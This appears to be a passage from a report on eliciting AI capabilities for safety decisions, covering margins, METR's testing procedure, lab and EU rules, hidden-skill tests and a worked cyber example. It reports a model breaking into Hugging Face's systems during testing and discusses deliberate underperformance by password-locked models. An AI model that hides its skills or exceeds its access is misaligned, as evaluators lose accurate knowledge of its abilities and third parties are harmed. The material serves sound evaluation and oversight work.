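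The raw trend can also be too low. Past scores on a neglected benchmark reflect little elicitation effort, so a well-funded team can produce a sudden jump. This may have happened on Cybench. If few teams have worked on a benchmark, a forecaster should allow for such a jump, even if the past scores form a smooth line.

The objection doesn't apply to users with a fixed budget, even if effort keeps growing elsewhere. A pharmacy that can spend five cents per prescription needs a forecast of what five cents will buy. A trend in the best scores that laboratories achieve at any cost could make the system the pharmacy can afford look years more advanced than it is.

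## Setting a margin and writing the estimate

People usually correct a capability estimate because someone has to act on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger thresholds in each area it tracks. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI can't deploy it until it has safeguards against the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

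Both thresholds describe what a model can do, not what it scores on a test. For cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, among other things, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Someone has to decide which score on which test corresponds to that ability, and then set a safety margin, which is how far below that score a model must be to count as safe.

How wide the margin should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the loss if safeguards are missing when they were needed. Adding safeguards is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

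p > C / (C + L)

If a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whenever p is above 10%. To check this, it can find the score that the model has a 10% chance of exceeding and see whether that score is above the threshold. Nobody can estimate L accurately for a catastrophe, but if L is much larger than C, a best estimate slightly below the threshold doesn't justify inaction, because p is still close to 50%.

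### METR's procedure, step by step

METR's elicitation guidelines describe how to get a score to which a margin can be applied. METR wanted a small team to be able to finish the whole evaluation in about a month, for a few million dollars.

1. Prepare the model. Train it at least to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. Give it a command line, space to reason and a way to manage long tasks. If there are several versions, use the one that performs best.
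2. Improve it on development tasks. Find the most important causes of failure, fix what you can, and repeat. You may stop once you have removed all the spurious failures and dealt with every other major cause, or with the top five if new kinds of failure keep appearing.
3. Run it on separate test tasks. The computing budget for each task should be at least twice what a person's labour on it would cost.
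4. Read every run that fell short of full marks and sort the failures by how easily more work would fix them.
5. Look for warning signs. A much higher score on the development tasks suggests overfitting, and failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If the total falls after the testers exclude or rerun some runs, they may be gaming the result.
6. Apply the same procedure to a well-known model and check that the result is reasonable.
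7. Add the margin and write a report. The testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically, and that the margin covers what further work would add.

Step 4 can change the score a lot. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs. Of the 60 failures, 20 are spurious (refusals and crashed tools), 10 are trade-offs (such as too much checking) and 30 are real errors of reasoning, which stay as failures. The guidelines let testers either rerun the 20 spurious failures with the problem fixed or count them as successes. If 13 of the reruns succeed, the score is 53%. Counting all 20 as successes is quicker and gives 60%, but it assumes that the model would have made no other mistake in those runs. Testers may treat the trade-offs as spurious too, which could raise the score to as much as 70%.

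METR's *Resources* page lists ways this can go wrong in both directions. The score is too high if testers treat real failures as spurious. It is too low if they treat spurious failures as real, or if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a specific failure. A reader of the final report should ask how many failures the testers classed as real and how many as spurious.

Testers also need enough runs to rule out luck. Under METR's protocol, a team that wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold must keep testing until the whole 95% confidence interval is below it, or treat the model as above the threshold. The team has to correct for stopping early, because a team that stops at the first favourable result will sometimes have got that result by chance.

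METR suggests that its GPT-4 study, described earlier, could inform the choice of margin. A team with a raw model would need a margin of about 25 points, the gain from OpenAI's post-training, while a team with a finished product would need about 8 points, the gain from METR's own work. However, later re-tests of other models found much bigger gains.

METR also suggests checking the declarations afterwards. Another team can try to beat the score, and anyone can later compare the model's performance with the projection. Without such checks, a company that always sets its margin too small will never find out.

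### What companies and the EU require

As of December 2026, the main rules differ in how much they specify about elicitation. The European Union's code of practice explicitly requires elicitation to match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model.

OpenAI's framework sets the goal of measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" but doesn't specify a minimum amount of work. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework treats any one-time elicitation "as a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework but was still applying the existing thresholds in September.

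Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no specific elicitation rule in version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still listed as the latest on Anthropic's policy page on December 2. Anthropic promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations.

Google added a second set of levels in September 2026. These "tracked tiers" are below the company's red lines for weapons of mass destruction and for misalignment (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published the next month, has a section on elicitation and assesses the model's weapons-related abilities against both sets of levels.

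Anthropic's 2023 policy required testers to use 1% of compute on elicitation and to keep a sixfold "buffer" between the model and the threshold, measured in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these numbers with a general duty to match the expected efforts of adversaries and to estimate informally what further scaling and research would add.

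Anthropic (2026) says it could not confidently predict the buffer with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It also admits that some of its evaluations at the time lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

The sixfold buffer was probably too small anyway. If a company tests its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a sixfold buffer leaves only a factor of 1.5 for everything else. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, by a rough measure. A thorough test already includes some of them, but one good new enhancement after release could easily use up the margin.

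Outsiders can check whether a company followed a numerical rule, even if the rule itself is wrong. They can hardly check whether a company put in "significant effort" unless it publishes its budgets, methods and hours. A rule that requires significant effort therefore also needs the kind of disclosure described in this report's nine-item list.

### Whose effort the estimate has to match

The thresholds name very different people:

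| Rule | Who or what the estimate has to cover |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | A "novice" with basic relevant training |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or the model working alone with laboratory equipment |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | The model with tools and no human help |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
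| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| EU code of practice | Likely misusers, and the expected use |

Most of the entries describe how much someone knows about biology or how much money they have, but not how good they are at elicitation. Someone with no training in biology may be an excellent programmer and build a better harness than the testers did. If the threat is a novice in biology, testers should limit the biology expertise they put into the prompts, but not the quality of the software.

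An estimate also needs an expiry date. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of its models, every three to six months. It must also produce a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. OpenAI evaluates models during development and before deployment, using automated tests that are easy to run and occasional deeper ones. If the next assessment is six months away, the margin has to cover six months of improvements in prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning.

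### Testing the testers with a hidden skill

Testers rarely know how much of a model's ability they have missed, because they don't know its full ability. One solution is to hide a skill in a model and see whether testers can find it. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, did this with models that show a skill only when the prompt contains a password.

Some of these were ordinary "password-locked" models, trained to act less capable without the password. The researchers made others with a new method based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the internal activity behind a behaviour. They then tried to recover the skills without the password, using prompting, activation steering (changing the model's internal signals while it runs) and fine-tuning. The circuit-breaking models were harder to unlock.

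On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. A team that had tried prompting only on multiple-choice questions would have trusted it too much, so testers should validate a method on the kind of task they care about. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can use it. Combining techniques also seemed to help.

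We can express the result as the share of the hidden skill that a method recovers:

share = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

In an invented example, a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password, so the lock hides 40 points of skill. Better prompts raise the locked score to 30%, recovering a quarter of those points. Fine-tuning raises it to 56%, recovering 90%. But fine-tuning might have taught the model something new, so the testers give the same training to a similar model that never had the skill. If that model rises from 20% to 26%, about 6 of the 36 points the first model gained from fine-tuning probably came from teaching.

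Tests like this also help estimate d, the probability that a test reveals a capability the model has. If a procedure finds the hidden skill in 9 of 10 locked models, d is about 0.9, and a failure on a new model lowers the estimated probability that it has the capability from 50% to 9%. But with only ten models, d could plausibly be as low as 0.55, in which case the same failure would lower the estimate only to 31%.

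A locked model is also an easier case than many real ones, because its skill is complete and only needs to be switched on. An ordinary model may have parts of a skill that nobody has combined. Fine-tuning also needs examples, and as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can supply examples of a type of security flaw that humans haven't discovered. A procedure that fails on locked models is therefore not good enough, but one that succeeds may still miss skills in ordinary models.

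A model may also underperform deliberately, and more elicitation effort may not fix this. In that case, OpenAI's framework calls for either a method that overcomes the underperformance or "a conservative upper bound" on the results.

### Can an evaluation ever set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart answer no, at least while evaluators can only observe behaviour. They point out that evaluators have no way to recognise the best possible elicitation, and that a model can learn during the task. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous job may look safe, but it could pick up the missing skills from documents or from its own trial and error while doing the job.

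They also doubt the assumption, common in safety frameworks, that a milder "precursor" ability will appear early enough to warn of a dangerous one. The dangerous ability may follow before the next test, or both may appear at once because of a common cause, such as a new elicitation method that improves both.

OpenAI's description of its results as a lower bound fits this view, but it creates a problem for anyone relying on the results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that evaluations give a lower bound when their whole point is to get an upper one. A company that releases a model because the model is below a threshold is making a claim about what it can't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

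The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is to bound what certain people could do with a model by a certain date, rather than everything it could ever do. A decision needs only the narrower bound, which can be a probability. To estimate it, testers can measure how often their methods find hidden skills, collect the gains from past re-tests, and pay an outside team to try to beat their score. If a strong team with better access gains 2 points in a month, a sudden gain of 30 points by a weaker group becomes much less likely, though not impossible.

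Barnett and Thiergart partly accept this. They agree that evaluations could in principle assess misuse if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding every dangerous use and nobody steals the model. In 2024, they thought it extremely likely that actual evaluations fell short of this, and Anthropic's admission about missing techniques suggests they were at least partly right.

Whether the next gain will resemble past ones remains in dispute. For a closed model, a known type of attacker and a period of six months, past re-tests are relevant evidence, and a probabilistic upper bound is reasonable. For a model with public weights, the bound would have to cover years of work by anyone in the world, and few re-tests cover anything similar. The case mentioned earlier, of an AI system that acts against its developers, is harder still. In those two cases, Barnett and Thiergart's argument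 is more convincing, and safety has to depend on something other than a low score.

### When the margin is too wide

Even when errors in one direction could be catastrophic, an enormous margin has a drawback, because precautions can delay development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, the company determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra before it was sure, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

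OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which is much less than a fifth of the company's total computing power. OpenAI introduced these measures partly because the estimate of Astra was uncertain, but also because another of its models had recently broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

In this case, the early action looks justified, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, after more evaluations, that the model met the threshold. The break-in shows the harm that can result from too narrow a margin. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

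A wide margin isn't always sensible just because one led to a correct alarm. Unnecessary restrictions keep a model from people who would use it well, including those who defend networks. If the margin is so wide that every new model crosses the threshold, the test no longer affects the decision, and the company has little reason to run it carefully.

A usable margin can also become too wide with age. In 2024, METR suggested that a model with a time horizon of less than an hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold scale-up. In 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at over two hours, on a slightly different definition. No leading model can now pass on that basis, so the rule can't be used to distinguish safer ones from more dangerous ones.

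Strict rules can even make the tests worse. Anthropic used to repeat its evaluations every three months, but found that this forced teams to test often rather than well, so it lengthened the interval to six months.

A better approach is to use a wide margin for cheap responses and a narrower one for expensive ones. METR recommends that when a model crosses an early threshold, developers should often pause and build better tests before paying for costly protections. Google's lower tiers could work similarly. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If a model was too close, Anthropic would strengthen the safeguards while running a follow-up assessment.

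METR itself points out that, under this approach, a company that designs new tests after crossing a line will be under pressure to design ones that give the answer it wants. Independent experts should therefore review the new tests, preferably before anyone sees the results.

### One estimate, from first score to final statement

Suppose a company is deciding in December 2026 whether to add strict safeguards to a closed model, and its next assessment is six months away. It has 100 network-intrusion tasks that nobody used during development. The model crosses the company's threshold if a well-funded criminal group could use it to solve 60 of them. A miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the company will add the safeguards if the chance that the model crosses the threshold is above 10%.

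The reference effort is five runs per task with up to 128 million tokens each, in the best harness available. A task counts as solved if one of the five runs succeeds, because an intruder can tell whether an attack worked and retry if it didn't. The testers begin with a much smaller budget.

| Stage | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| First test, 2 million tokens per run | 30 |
| Same budget, refusals removed and a scoring bug repaired | 35 |
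| 4 million tokens | 39 |
| 8 million tokens | 42 |
| 16 million tokens | 43 |
| 32 million tokens | 44 |
| Projection for 128 million tokens | 46 |

The curve is still rising slowly. The last doubling added one task, a slope of 1/0.301, or about 3.3 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Two more doublings at that rate would add two tasks, which gives the projection of 46. With 100 tasks, the projection's standard error is about 5 points.

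The testers then allow for later gains, using a record of eight similar models that other teams re-tested within six months. The re-tests recovered 0%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 10%, 14%, 20% and 35% of the points the models had missed. The median is 8%, which would take the new model from 46 to about 50. The largest would take it to 65.

To combine the uncertainties, the testers treat the eight past gains as equally likely and the current level as normally distributed around 46. The median forecast is 51 tasks, with an 80% range from 43 to 63. The chance of reaching 60 is about 16%, so the company should add the safeguards, even though the first score was only half the threshold. The margin is 19 points, the difference between the top of the range (63) and the best measured score (44).

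The 16% depends heavily on one past case. Without the 35% gain, the chance of reaching 60 would be about 5%, and the company would not act. Suppose the model in that case was first run in a harness that deleted its reasoning, and transcripts from the current evaluation show no such fault. That would be a good reason to give the case less weight, but at half weight the chance is still 11%. Once the company has seen that the case decides the outcome, an outside reviewer should choose whether to drop it altogether.

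The final statement could read:

> The model solves at least 44 of 100 held-out intrusion tasks with 32 million tokens per run and refusals removed. A task counts as solved if one of five runs succeeds. With 128 million tokens per run, we expect the model to solve 46. We expect 51 after allowing for methods that a well-funded group could find by June 2027, with an 80% range of 43 to 63 and a 16% chance of reaching the threshold of 60. This assumes that the weights stay private and that the model did not underperform deliberately. The estimate expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if the company trains the model further.

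The testers should also list the evidence that would change their minds:

- A full test at 128 million tokens. If the model solved 52 tasks, the chance of reaching 60 would rise to about 33%. If it solved only 44, the chance would still be about 13%, so this test alone can't clear the model.
- More re-tests of similar models. Eight more with gains like the seven smaller ones would lower the chance to about 10%.
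- An attempt by an outside team to beat the score. A gain of more than a few tasks within a month would mean that the original testers had missed something, and that the whole curve needs measuring again.
- A leak of the weights. Attackers could then fine-tune the model for as long as they liked, and neither the range nor the expiry date would apply.
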